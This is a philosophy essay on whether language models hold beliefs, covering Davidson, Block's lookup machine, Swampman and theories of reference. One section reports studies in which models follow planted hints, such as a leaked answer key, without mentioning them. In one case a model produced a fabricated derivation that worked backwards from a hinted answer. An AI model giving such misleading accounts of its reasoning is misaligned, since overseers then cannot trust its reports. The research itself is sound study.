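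When one belief changes, logic alone does not determine which others ought to change. Someone who comes to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law could conclude that the year is a different length, or that something else keeps it the same. Slocum and colleagues had to write several paragraphs of background for each claim, partly to settle such questions. To decide whether a model has revised its beliefs sensibly, researchers must judge what it would be reasonable to conclude, as an interpreter does with a person.

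Holism rules out some claims about what a model believes, although a critic may object that it fits any probe result, because a holist can say that the probe has found a belief if its scores cohere and is at fault if they don't. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" and a probe scores the sentence at 0.99, but nothing else the model says or does reflects this. A holist has to deny that the model believes the tower is in Rome, while someone who thinks that a belief is a stored sentence could say that it does. A holist would say that the model that used the inverse cube law in its calculations and rejected it in an essay partly believes the law, and that no single score could express this.

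## Whether facts about internal mechanism can defeat a belief attribution

Suppose a ferry company's chatbot has given travellers sensible answers for a year, and its users would all say it believes that the last boat leaves at nine. Engineers then examine the program and find that it only copies out replies that somebody wrote in advance. A holist can dismiss a probe whose score fits nothing else a system does, but this discovery concerns how the chatbot produces everything it says. There are three positions on whether such a discovery matters:

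- *Irrelevance*: a system's mechanism never matters to what it believes.
- *Evidence*: the mechanism matters only because it helps us work out how the system would behave in situations nobody has tried. The engineers might learn that the chatbot has no reply to questions about bicycles, for example.
- *Disqualification*: some mechanisms rule out belief, even in a system that would behave perfectly in every situation.

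Dennett holds a version of the evidence position, on which a system's insides matter only if they improve our predictions of what it will do. Davidson's view is close to this, and Byrne notes in *Interpretivism* that neither of them thinks an ideal interpreter needs to open the subject's head. But Davidson also imagined finding a radio receiver inside Art, an artificial man, and this is a case of disqualification. Lewis, who started from all the physical facts about Karl, accepts disqualification more generally, because he defined beliefs as inner states with certain causal roles, so a system with no states in those roles would have no beliefs.

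McDowell could accept that some mechanisms disqualify a system from having beliefs, as long as the test is whether the system responds to reasons and not whether it resembles a human brain. He holds that a complete account of someone's mechanism does not discredit their reasons, which seems to make mechanism irrelevant. But he also requires a thinker to respond to reasons as reasons, and studying a system's mechanism might show that nothing in it does.

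### Block's machine

In 1981 the American philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine much like the ferry company's chatbot. It works as follows:

1. Programmers list all the conversations that people could type in an hour in which one party's remarks are sensible throughout.
2. A judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
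3. The judge replies with C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on.

The programmers could give the machine a consistent personality by writing the replies Block's Aunt Bertha would give. It would then reply sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it would have "the intelligence of a toaster". He uses "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason, so his argument applies to belief as well. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He claims only that at least one kind of processing rules out intelligence, and he would count Martians as intelligent even if their mental processes were very different from ours.

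The list would be absurdly long. Suppose a machine has a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces and deals only with exchanges of 20 pieces, or about fifteen words. To have an entry for every possible exchange, it needs

50,000²⁰ = 5²⁰ × 10⁸⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴ entries.

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store about a hundred trillion entries. Block estimates that there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour of conversation, counting only meaningful sentences.

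Given these numbers, a language model can't be a machine of this kind. Llama 3.3 70B has about 70 billion weights, far too few to hold a separate reply to every short exchange. It may have memorised some replies, but it must produce most in another way. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber concludes that no memorising machine could pass such a conversational test, and *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) uses this conclusion to defend testing intelligence by behaviour. If he is right, a good enough conversation is evidence about the mechanism. Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because the view he opposes is about what intelligence *is*.

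Block seems right on that point. If belief depends only on actual and potential behaviour, then a machine that matched Aunt Bertha in every possible conversation would believe everything her conversation shows that she believes. Someone who holds this view can accept that conclusion, but they must then accept that a list and a search routine are enough for a mind. Or they can require a thinker to work without such explosive growth in storage or search. But that requirement is a condition on internal processing, so, as Block points out, adding it gives up the view.

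Byrne suggests that an interpretivist can also let the ideal interpreter know about any inner facts that count against belief. In a case of Christopher Peacocke's that he discusses, a computer on Mars controls a human body with no brain, using a vast list of what a typical human would do given any past history and present stimulation. Peacocke denies that the body has any propositional attitudes. Byrne finds this debatable and thinks the Martian setting misleads us, because our verdict should be the same if the computer were small enough to fit inside the skull. If so, an interpretivist who agrees with Peacocke can't appeal to the remote control and has to explain why control by such a list rules out propositional attitudes.

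Block's example of a chess player suggests an explanation. Jones plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves in his game against the other. His moves are brilliant, but the grandmasters thought of them. Similarly, if Block's machine makes a pun, one of the programmers thought of it. The programmers also worked out why each reply makes sense after the earlier remarks, and the machine only looks up the reply. Followers of Davidson can therefore deny that the machine has beliefs on the grounds that the reasoning behind its replies is someone else's, without identifying beliefs with any particular kind of inner state.

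However, if any mechanism can disqualify a system from having beliefs, neuroscientists could in principle discover that humans have it, so belief is not completely safe from science. Block considers what he would say if people turned out to work like his machine. He is not sure, but suggests that if "intelligence" refers to whatever humans do, he would have to call the machine intelligent. He compares the question to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" This particular discovery is impossible in practice because the machine's list is too large for any brain to hold. An eliminativist would have to find some other disqualifying mechanism and show that people have it.

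### Why a reason has to be a cause

Davidson's theory of action gives him a further reason to care about what goes on inside a thinker. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers before 1963 thought that reasons could not be causes. On this view, if Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude, the decision explained his kneeling but did not cause it. One suggestion was that a reason explains an act by placing it in a pattern that makes sense of it.

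Davidson replied that an act can fit several patterns at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who moves his hand and wants to swat a fly, relieve a cramp and wave to someone. Any of these aims would make the movement reasonable, but he may have acted on only one. In a passage reproduced in *Davidson’s “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”*, Davidson says that someone can have a reason and perform the act, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it". He concluded that the reason the man moved his hand is the one that caused him to move it. We can explain a theorem without causes, by deriving it from axioms, but the man's three aims justify his movement equally well, so something other than justification has to distinguish the one he acted on. Later philosophers have offered non-causal answers, though Davidson's became the dominant view.

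This gives internal findings a role that the constitutive view seemed to deny them. An interpreter who asks only what would make sense of the movement cannot choose between the fly, the cramp and the greeting. She may be able to tell from what he does next, for instance if he keeps flexing his fingers after the fly has gone. But a neurologist might also find that signals from the cramped muscle started the movement before he saw either the fly or his friend. In that case, he did not move his hand *because* he wanted to wave.

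The finding defeats an explanation that cites his wish to wave, but we can still attribute the wish to him. We would lose all grounds for attributing it only if the supposed wish never affected anything he did, said or thought.

Davidson's requirement does not by itself exclude Block's machine. If a traveller had mentioned a car earlier in the conversation, the machine would have reached a different place in its list and recommended a different ferry. An interpreter could call being at that place "believing that the traveller has a car" and correctly say that this belief caused the recommendation. To exclude the machine, we must also require that the connection between the belief and the recommendation not be merely one that the programmers worked out for it.

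### Whether models state the reasons they act on

Many language models write a "chain of thought", a series of steps towards an answer. Davidson's question also applies to these steps, which look like the model's reasons. Researchers usually plant a hint in the prompt to test whether the steps include what changed the answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues found that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

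In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a larger experiment with 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. The experiment counted the cases in which a model switched to that answer, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the written reasoning in those cases acknowledged the hint. The table gives the results for the five text hints.

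| Hint | Answers changed, out of 5,976 | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

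The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of 10,276 cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. These figures depend heavily on the method. A different way of classifying the same cases gave 82.6 per cent overall. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice Chen's figure, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. Young also ran each question only once with each hint, so some of the switches may have happened by chance. Still, every model sometimes switched to the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint.

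Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including the more recent GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They used only questions that each model could usually answer correctly, and compared how often it chose the hinted answer with and without the hint. When the hint simply stated an answer, GPT-5.5 chose that answer without mentioning the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose it when given no hint. For two other models the difference was only 3 points. When the models had to work out the hint, for instance by doing arithmetic, most of them followed it without saying so at a rate close to chance, and the difference for GPT-5.5 was 5 points. Opus 4.8 still often followed these hints but almost always said so. So a model's text is a better guide to its reasons when the model needs the text to do the reasoning.

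When a model's written reasoning omits a hint it was given, that does not prove that the stated reasons had no effect on its answer. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that tests based on omitted hints overstate how misleading written reasoning is. A hint might influence the reasoning, which might then produce the answer. In that case the written steps are among the causes of the answer, even though they leave out the hint. *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* adds that training rewards text that helps a model reach the right answer. Writing down an intermediate result helps with that, whereas mentioning a typical hint does not.

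Internal evidence can sometimes show whether a model's account of its reasoning is incomplete or false. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how activations inside a Claude model led to its answer. The model was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote what looked like a derivation, but the trace showed that it had worked backwards from 4 and chosen an intermediate value of 0.8 to get there. In another example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using a stored pattern for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying digits.

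Results about written reasoning itself support the same conclusion. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares cases in which the same model gave opposite answers to the same question. The two pieces of reasoning were typically 96 per cent as similar as when the answers agreed, although GPT-4o's reasoning did change. If nearly the same text can precede either answer, the text probably didn't determine which answer the model gave. But a measure of overall similarity could miss one decisive step.

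These findings defeat explanations of how a model reached its answers. Haiku did not get its sum by carrying digits, but that is no reason to deny that it believes 36 + 59 is 95. People also misreport their reasons. If an interviewer prefers a candidate because of his accent but sincerely cites his experience, we conclude that she is wrong about why she chose him, but we still think she has beliefs about him.

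A hint is often a good reason to choose an answer, since someone who wants the right answer and sees an answer key has grounds to follow it. Young's sixth hint only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, which gives nobody a reason to choose it. It changed 186 answers, about 3 per cent of the runs, whereas the leaked answer key changed 54 per cent. The models in this experiment therefore responded mostly to what could count as reasons, even when they didn't report them.

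Experiments on a model's behaviour can sometimes show why it did something better than looking inside it can. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied a mistake by the model Gemma-3-27B, which misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code could return in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two quantities in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared only once in 30 attempts, so the names had misled the model. They then tested whether three tools for reading activations could help another model predict the effects of such changes, but none improved on predictions from the conversation alone. The comparison excluded methods that intervene on activations, which might do better.

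### "It only predicts the next word"

Some people argue that language models have no beliefs because they only predict the next word. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call this an etiological argument because it appeals to the causes of the model's behaviour. In one version, beliefs are *superfluous* because prediction already explains why the model says what it does. This version works only if the explanation by prediction competes with the explanation by belief and is better.

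Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that explaining a system's output by its mechanism competes with attributing beliefs to it. Neurons explain what people say, yet few conclude from this that people have no beliefs. A critic who denies that models have beliefs on these grounds must either draw the same conclusion about people or explain why models are different. Predicting text also involves many other tasks. To continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" correctly, a system has to complete an argument. It might do so without having learned to reason, but the task doesn't prevent it from learning to.

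They also doubt that prediction is the better explanation. It is simpler because it does not mention beliefs, but it fits anything a model could say. If we suppose instead that a model can keep track of what people believe, we can expect it to pass new tests of that ability, and we may be wrong.

A gigantic list of replies, like Block's machine, could predict the next word, and so could a thoughtful person who had read the conversation. "It predicts the next word" therefore describes what a system does but not how, so it cannot disqualify the system from having beliefs. The argument needs a description of the mechanism, such as "it looks up a stored reply", which might disqualify it.

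In particular cases, a cruder explanation can still defeat one that cites beliefs. In an old riddle, a surgeon refuses to operate on a boy whose father has just died in a crash, saying, "That boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski and colleagues report that some models gave this answer even when the riddle stressed that the surgeon was male. Those models were evidently following a familiar pattern rather than the text they had just read. But people make similar mistakes. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, though Noah took them. Such mistakes count against particular explanations that cite beliefs, but not against attributing beliefs at all.

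Another version of the argument is that a model's mechanism or history *excludes* mental states because it lacks something they require. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a model's text has no communicative intent behind it, partly because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that models might learn to represent people's intentions from text or from human feedback. The critic has to show that they don't, and that belief or understanding requires whatever is missing. Grzankowski and colleagues are more sympathetic to debunking when a model reports conscious experiences, since training on human reports of experience may fully explain the model's reports.

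Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that people's readiness to attribute beliefs to models is some evidence for such attributions, which further findings could defeat. This evidence is fairly weak. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by matching keywords, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that attributing a mind to ELIZA was a mistake. They rely more on the claim that a model might satisfy some undemanding accounts of belief. Their main example is Fodor's account, on which a belief is an internal state with the right content and causal role. Applying that account to a model requires knowledge of its internals, because behaviour alone does not show that it has such a state.

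### The complaint that interpretivism finds too many minds

In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita objects that interpretivism attributes mental states far too freely. We can make sense of a robot vacuum cleaner by saying that it wants to clean the flat, or of the chess computer Deep Blue by saying that it knows how to play. But DeVita thinks these descriptions may not match what the machines are doing, since Deep Blue might be "crunching state transition data instead of pondering chess moves".

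That contrast assumes a machine cannot do both, an assumption Grzankowski and colleagues question. The vacuum cleaner is a better example. A few simple rules predict its movements at least as well as its supposed desires do, so even Dennett has little reason to attribute desires to it. Davidson would exclude it because it has no language and nothing like the large network of attitudes he required of a believer. Neither reply excludes Block's machine, which converses as well as Aunt Bertha, so interpretivists still need some condition on mechanism to answer the whole complaint.

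Chalmers avoids the complaint by speaking of "quasi-beliefs", which a system has if its behaviour is interpretable in terms of beliefs, whether or not it has real ones. DeVita finds such explanations hollow and proposes a vocabulary without psychological terms. It replaces knowledge with a "K-state", in which a query leads a system to find the relevant part of its stored information and produce an output, and belief with a "B-state", which adds an estimate of certainty between 0 and 1. This avoids calling a vacuum cleaner's states desires, but Block's machine also takes a query, finds the relevant part of its store and produces an output. That machine is not a thinker because it never worked out for itself why one remark is a sensible reply to another, and we cannot express that in DeVita's vocabulary.

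## Triangulation, causal history and Swampman as tests for text-trained models

Block's machine fails as a thinker because of its internal processing, but Davidson thought a system could also fail because of its history. From the 1980s he argued that a creature can think about tables or dogs only if it has a history of interacting with the world alongside another creature that responds to the same things, an arrangement he called triangulation. A language model that has processed millions of sentences about dogs but never encountered one may well lack such a history. Examining its weights and activations alone could not settle whether it does, because the condition concerns the model's past and surroundings.

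### Two people and a table

One of Davidson's examples is a child learning the word "table". Suppose Mina says "table" whenever she sees one, and her father smiles when she does. Before she speaks, light reflected from the table forms an image on her retina, and signals travel to her brain. Each of these events helps to cause her word, and so did the carpenter who made the table. If we consider Mina alone, the image on her retina is the best candidate for what she is responding to, because it always makes her say "table", whereas the table does so only if the light is good and nothing blocks her view.

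A second causal chain runs from the table to Mina's father, through different light and different eyes. He finds tables similar to one another and notices that Mina makes a similar sound whenever one is there. She notices that his smiles follow the sound. Davidson concluded that her word is about the table because the table is the cause the two chains share. He thought that without a second creature, the question of what she is responding to would have no answer, not just one that is harder for us to find.

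The father also introduces the idea of error. One day Mina says "table" at a piano stool, and he shakes his head. Their responses had matched until then, and the disagreement gives her an opportunity to learn that a thing may not be what she takes it to be. Davidson thought that nobody can have beliefs without grasping this possibility. A man who is surprised to find no coin in his pocket realises that his earlier belief was false. A mouse can tell cats from trees well, but it can't make sense of having mistaken something for a cat, so Davidson denied that it has the concept of a cat.

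Davidson thought that two creatures must communicate in language, not just respond to each other, to have beliefs, though they need not speak the same language. He did not credit monkeys with beliefs, even though some give different alarm calls for snakes, eagles and lions, and other monkeys react appropriately. He admitted that he could not prove that communication is the only source of the idea of error, but he could not think of another.

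### Whether a second person helps

In *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, Ludwig (2020) doubts that triangulation does either job. Suppose two people on a sofa are watching the news on television. Their responses share many causes, including the light in front of the screen, the screen, the signal in the cable, the distant events being reported and, eventually, the Big Bang. The nearest shared cause is the light, but they are talking about the events. A shared cause also doesn't settle how much of the television they mean by *it* when they talk about the television, which might be the screen alone or the whole set.

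A solitary person also seems able to discover mistakes. She can act on a calculation, run into trouble and find the error when she checks her work. Claudine Verheggen, who has defended Davidson's argument in a book with Robert Myers, replies that the two jobs have to be done together. A woman alone who returns to a blackberry bush and finds it bare might conclude that the berries have gone or that this is a different bush, and whichever she chooses will seem right to her. If a companion disagrees, they have to settle the matter between them, and what seems right to one of them no longer decides it.

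Ludwig objects that this account presupposes two people who can already think and disagree. If we assume that the woman alone can already think too, she can find evidence against her own beliefs, and the consequences of a wrong choice may reveal her mistake. To make the comparison fair, he imagines Robin, an exact physical copy of a living person, assembled by chance on a desert island from sand, sea water and coconuts. Robin behaves as the original would. She seems to look for berries, curse when they are gone and spell out "HELP" in stones.

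Perhaps some bizarre interpretation fits everything Robin does or would do as well as the natural one, so that nothing settles what she is thinking. Now suppose that Friday, a copy of the original's best friend, has appeared on the same island. If a bizarre interpretation fits Robin, a matching one should fit Friday, and when the two meet and argue about a bush, the bizarre interpretations should fit together just as the natural ones do. Friday's arrival therefore doesn't resolve the ambiguity. If no bizarre interpretation fits Robin, she had definite thoughts before she met anyone. Ludwig has not proved that the bizarre interpretations would fit together, but a defender of Davidson needs to explain why they wouldn't.

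Davidson could retreat to the weaker claim that a thinker must be *able* to communicate. Montminy, in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, argues that Davidson's reasons support at most this claim, and also that triangulation does not remove the ambiguity. The weaker claim is more plausible, and it makes a thinker's actual past much less important.

### Swampman

Robin resembles Swampman, a character Davidson invented in 1987. Davidson imagined standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree nearby. His body is reduced to its elements, and by coincidence the tree turns into a perfect physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, seems to greet Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and appears to write articles on radical interpretation, and nobody can tell the difference.

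Davidson concluded that Swampman has no thoughts and means nothing by the sounds he makes. Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends because he has never met them. He doesn't mean *house* by the sound "house" because he never learned it in a setting that would give it that meaning. Davidson thought that Swampman could come to have thoughts despite his accidental origin, but would need time to acquire a causal history.

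Many philosophers reject this conclusion. Swampman plausibly can't remember a house he has never entered, but when he steps round a puddle, the obvious explanation is that he sees it and wants dry feet. That explanation doesn't seem to depend on his having seen puddles before. Ludwig takes this more moderate view of Robin. Some of her remarks are neither true nor false, because they contain names that refer to nothing when the speaker has no past, but we can interpret most of her other remarks as we would the original person's.

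The conclusion that Swampman has no thoughts is also hard to reconcile with radical interpretation. An interpreter who didn't know about the lightning would attribute the same beliefs to Swampman as to Davidson, and nothing Swampman did would show that she was wrong. Davidson can reply that a subject's history is part of the evidence, as it was for the man who kept a promise by going to the opera. This reply makes the conclusion consistent with his other views, but it doesn't explain why someone without a past should have no thoughts.

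Other critics call the case uninformative. We learned to attribute thoughts to creatures whose abilities come from experience, so it isn't clear that our reactions to Swampman, who has no past experience, reveal anything about thought. Davidson never said how much time Swampman would need to acquire thoughts. If an afternoon among trees and people is enough, the two sides disagree only about whether he has thoughts during that afternoon, and his behaviour gives no sign of when he acquires them.

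The story does not help eliminativists, because people do have pasts. If Davidson is right, it also shows that a brain scan alone could never establish that someone has beliefs, since Swampman's brain is just like Davidson's. Unlike Swampman, a language model has a history, because it acquired its abilities by training on text that people wrote about houses and puddles. The question is whether that is the right kind of history for having beliefs.

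### What a typed conversation leaves out

In *Turing's Test*, Davidson (1990) asked whether a typed conversation could reveal thought. Alan Turing had proposed a game in which an interrogator puts typed questions to a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. In Davidson's simpler version, the interrogator questions a single object and has to decide whether it is thinking.

Davidson agreed with Turing that much of what the screen hides is irrelevant. If a friend turned out to have hatched from an egg, or to be made of silicon, Davidson would still count the friend as a thinker. He also agreed that a long series of sensible answers can't be an accident and must have some thinking behind it. But, as with Block's machine, the thinking may be the programmer's. If the programmer gave the machine only rules for relating words to other words, and none for relating words to things,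 it would mean nothing by its answers.

Davidson therefore wanted the object brought out from behind the screen, so that the interrogator could watch how its words depend on things they can both observe. Even this might mislead her, because engineers could give a computer sensors and a program that makes it announce "That's a dog" whenever a dog is near. Davidson compares this computer with a person who has only met "cogs", creatures that look exactly like dogs but aren't. This person's word "dog" applies to cogs, so calling a real dog a "dog" is a mistake, though an onlooker would notice nothing wrong.

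We can usually assume that people learned the word "dog" from dogs, but we can't assume this about a machine, so the interrogator has to watch it for long enough to see some of its history. Davidson concluded that a computer could think, but only if it physically resembled a person in important ways and had an appropriate history. Reading its program would not settle whether it thinks, because a program specifies what to do with symbols but not what they stand for.

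Kuczynski, in *Davidson on Turing*, calls this reasoning fallacious. He accepts that some concepts require a causal connection with their objects, but denies that thought as such does. Arithmetic seems to support him, because people think about numbers, which don't cause anything. Davidson would answer that nobody could think about numbers without having many other thoughts, some of which depend on contact with ordinary things. That is plausible for human beings, who learn to count by counting things, but it is less clear that it must be true of every possible thinker.

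### Text, pictures and action

For a system to have thoughts about dogs, Davidson's account requires roughly the following:

- *Contact*: its responses trace back to dogs, or to things from which it could learn what a dog is.
- *A shared world*: it and another speaker respond to the same things and to each other.
- *Error*: it grasps that what it takes to be so may not be so.
- *Learning*: it acquired its responses from dealing with the world.

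A model trained only on text has indirect contact with the things the text describes. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that cats cause people to write about cats, and that this writing shapes the model, so a causal chain runs from cats to the model's activations. People can also think about things they know only from books, such as giant squid. But they have usually seen fish, or at least water, and Davidson thought that thoughts about distant things depend on basic cases of direct contact. The model has no such cases for animals or water, because it learned everything about them from sentences.

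A text-trained model might work out what lies behind the sentences. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an intelligent octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. They argued that it couldn't respond sensibly to a message about a newly invented catapult. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the octopus might form hypotheses about the islands, as scientists do about things too small to see. In an experiment they cite, networks that learned to predict sequences from a hidden process developed activations that matched the structure of that process. But Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure alone may not determine what a representation is about, because different things can share the same structure.

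The text-only model learns through constant correction, but during pretraining it is corrected against the next piece of text. If a writer mistook a wolf for a dog, training rewards the model for predicting "dog". A learner can also be corrected without understanding that it was wrong, as the mouse shows. Still, a text-only model is far better placed than the computers Davidson knew. In *Representation and Interpretation*, he denied that a computer with a flight timetable knows when the plane leaves Turin, because it doesn't know what a flight is or that Tuesday is a day. A language model can answer questions about these things, so it has at least something like the wide network of information he asked for.

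Text is the one sort of thing that a text-trained model encounters directly. If a user pastes in a paragraph and asks which sentence contradicts the first, she and the model both respond to the same paragraph. They can disagree about it, and either can point to the words that show the other is wrong. By Davidson's standards, the model therefore has a better claim to having thoughts about that paragraph than about dogs.

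A model trained on photographs as well as text has better contact with dogs, because a photograph of a dog depends on the dog, whatever anybody says about it. Goldstein and Levinstein describe models that represent words and images in a single space, so that a picture of a cat and the word "cat" can be connected. If people wrote captions for the training pictures, they and the model have responded to the same images. But it is unclear whether the shared object is the dog or the photograph, which is Ludwig's television problem again. The caption writers also never responded to the model, so this is at best half of the exchange Davidson described.

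An agent that acts among people comes much closer to triangulation. Suppose a household robot has a camera and a language model, and Anna asks it for a mug. It brings a bowl. She says, "That's a bowl," and it goes back for the mug. The next day it brings the mug at once. Anna and the robot have responded to the same objects and to each other, and she can see that its use of words depends on actual mugs and bowls. If the robot retains the correction, it has also learned from the world.

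This still doesn't establish that the robot understands error, because a simple device could change its behaviour whenever someone said "no". Anna would have better evidence if the robot explained that it had mistaken the bowl for a mug because a spoon handle was sticking out, and checked for spoons from then on. Davidson would then have little reason to deny that it has thoughts, unless he insisted on a closer physical resemblance to people.

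Ordinary conversation with users provides some of this but not all. If a woman types that her dog is limping, she is responding to the dog and the model is responding to her sentence. They may disagree about the cause of the limp, and she may correct the model with something the vet told her. The conversation therefore gives the idea of error a use, but the model cannot examine the dog. A chatbot's weights also usually stay fixed while it talks, so what it learns from her may not outlast the conversation. If Verheggen is right that the two jobs must be done together, conversation with users is not enough. If Ludwig is right that a second speaker adds nothing essential, a model does not need users in order to think, and having millions of them does not help.

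### Meaning that comes from other people

Many philosophers of language think it takes much less than this for a *word* to refer. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, rely on the view that a word refers through a chain of uses leading back to its object. Suppose Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She has never heard of Peano before, and her only belief about him is false, because Gödel proved it. When she repeats the claim, she is still talking about Peano, because she got the name from people who used it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model could inherit reference from human writers in the same way, if it belongs to their speech community.

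That condition may be demanding. Millière and Buckner note that Hilary Putnam, one of the founders of this view of reference, required speakers to intend to refer to the same kind of stuff as others do. They add that an inherited causal link may not be enough unless the system has also acquired functions that connect it with the world. Even if a model's words refer, it doesn't follow that the model believes anything. Davidson could accept that the word "dog" on the screen refers to dogs, because he allowed that a machine's output may have a meaning that people gave it.

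Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), examine the limits of this borrowed meaning, which they call "derivative". If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. But if a program that prints words at random happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, like one that the wind had traced in sand. Language models also write new sentences, but theirs are intelligible because people trained them on intelligible text, and would be gibberish if the training text were. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that even a model's new sentences can have derivative meaning, so we can explain most of what it writes without attributing beliefs to it.

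It is harder to explain how a name the model invents can refer to someone. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for them and describe their life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference from the training text if nobody had used it for him. Lederman and Mahowald also describe a task in which a model draws a new picture with typed characters and names its parts.

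People might supply the reference in some other way, but each suggestion runs into trouble:

- *Human feedback in training.* Models without it can probably perform the same task.
- *The developers' intentions.* Another team might have built the same model just to measure how probable sentences are.
- *The user's intentions.* A random process might have produced the same prompt.
- *The reader's interpretation.* If a frog's croak sounded like "rain" and reliably preceded rain, readers of the weather could learn from it, but the frog would not have said anything.

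On a standard theory, introducing a name requires intending it to refer to something, which a model with intentions could easily do. Lederman and Mahowald therefore count the new names that models produce as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, at least as an interpretivist understands them. They also have some sympathy with the reply that these names don't refer.

The Robespierre case is weaker than the drawing. The model may have chosen Robespierre and then named him, or it may have added one plausible detail after another until the description happened to fit him. Researchers could look for signs of Robespierre in its activations before the name appears, so internal evidence could bear on whether the model already intended to name him, even for someone who thinks intentions are patterns in behaviour.

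Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, agree that meaning requires intentions, but they deny that models have the right sort. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a cricket bat, and everyone who hears her assumes that is what she means. She has still said something false, because she meant the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think intentions also determine which language someone is speaking and what a name refers to. They cite Saul Kripke's example of a man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark. He got the name from other people, but he doesn't use it to refer to the emperor, because he doesn't intend to.

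On their view, a model's output is like an ant's trail that happens to spell out a sentence. We read it as if a competent speaker had written it, and they call the result "ersatz meaning". Ersatz meaning can still be useful. If someone asks which mammals can fly and a model outputs "bat", she will naturally think of the animal and learn something true.

The intentions they require are undemanding. An *implicit* intention is just a connection between an internal representation and what the speaker says, and a child can have one without any concept of meaning. But they argue that a model cannot have even an implicit intention, partly because it encodes "bat" the same way whether the word stands for the animal or the cricket bat. This is true only of the first step. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer of the network then updates the representation of a word in light of the words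 before it, so "bat" can have different activations after "the cave was home to a" and after "she swung the". If the activations for the animal led the model to write "bat", the model would seem to have much of what an implicit intention requires.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's deeper objection involves an imagined community whose language has the same grammar as English but entirely different meanings, and whose writings have exactly the same statistical patterns as ours. A model trained on those writings would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on ours. They conclude that models respond to patterns in text and not to meaning. But someone who learned "dog" from cogs that looked just like dogs could have the same brain as someone who learned it from dogs, and Davidson would still say that they mean different things. The objection shows that a model's weights don't determine what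 its words are about, but for Davidson, a person's brain doesn't determine what their words are about either.

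## Second nature and whether training on language can produce it

Davidson thought that a creature needs a certain kind of past for its words to be about anything. McDowell also thinks the past matters, because nobody is born able to respond to reasons as reasons. People acquire that ability as they grow up, above all by learning a language. Language models are trained on more human writing than anyone could read in a lifetime, and philosophers disagree about whether this training can give them the same ability.

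### What upbringing explains

Leila, who is two, takes her cousin's spade because she wants it. Her aunt gives it back to him and tells Leila that it's his. At first the words mean little to her except that she is about to lose the spade. By six, she treats the fact that it's his as a reason to ask first, and she can tell when that reason no longer applies, for instance when he has lent it to her for the afternoon.

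McDowell calls this sort of upbringing *Bildung*, German for education or formation, and the resulting ability second nature. His model is Aristotle's ethics, in which a decent upbringing opens people's eyes to what they ought to do. McDowell extends the idea to reasons of every kind, including reasons for belief. He gives language the central role because he regards it as "a store of historically accumulated wisdom about what is a reason for what". Each generation inherits this store and has a duty to keep criticising it.

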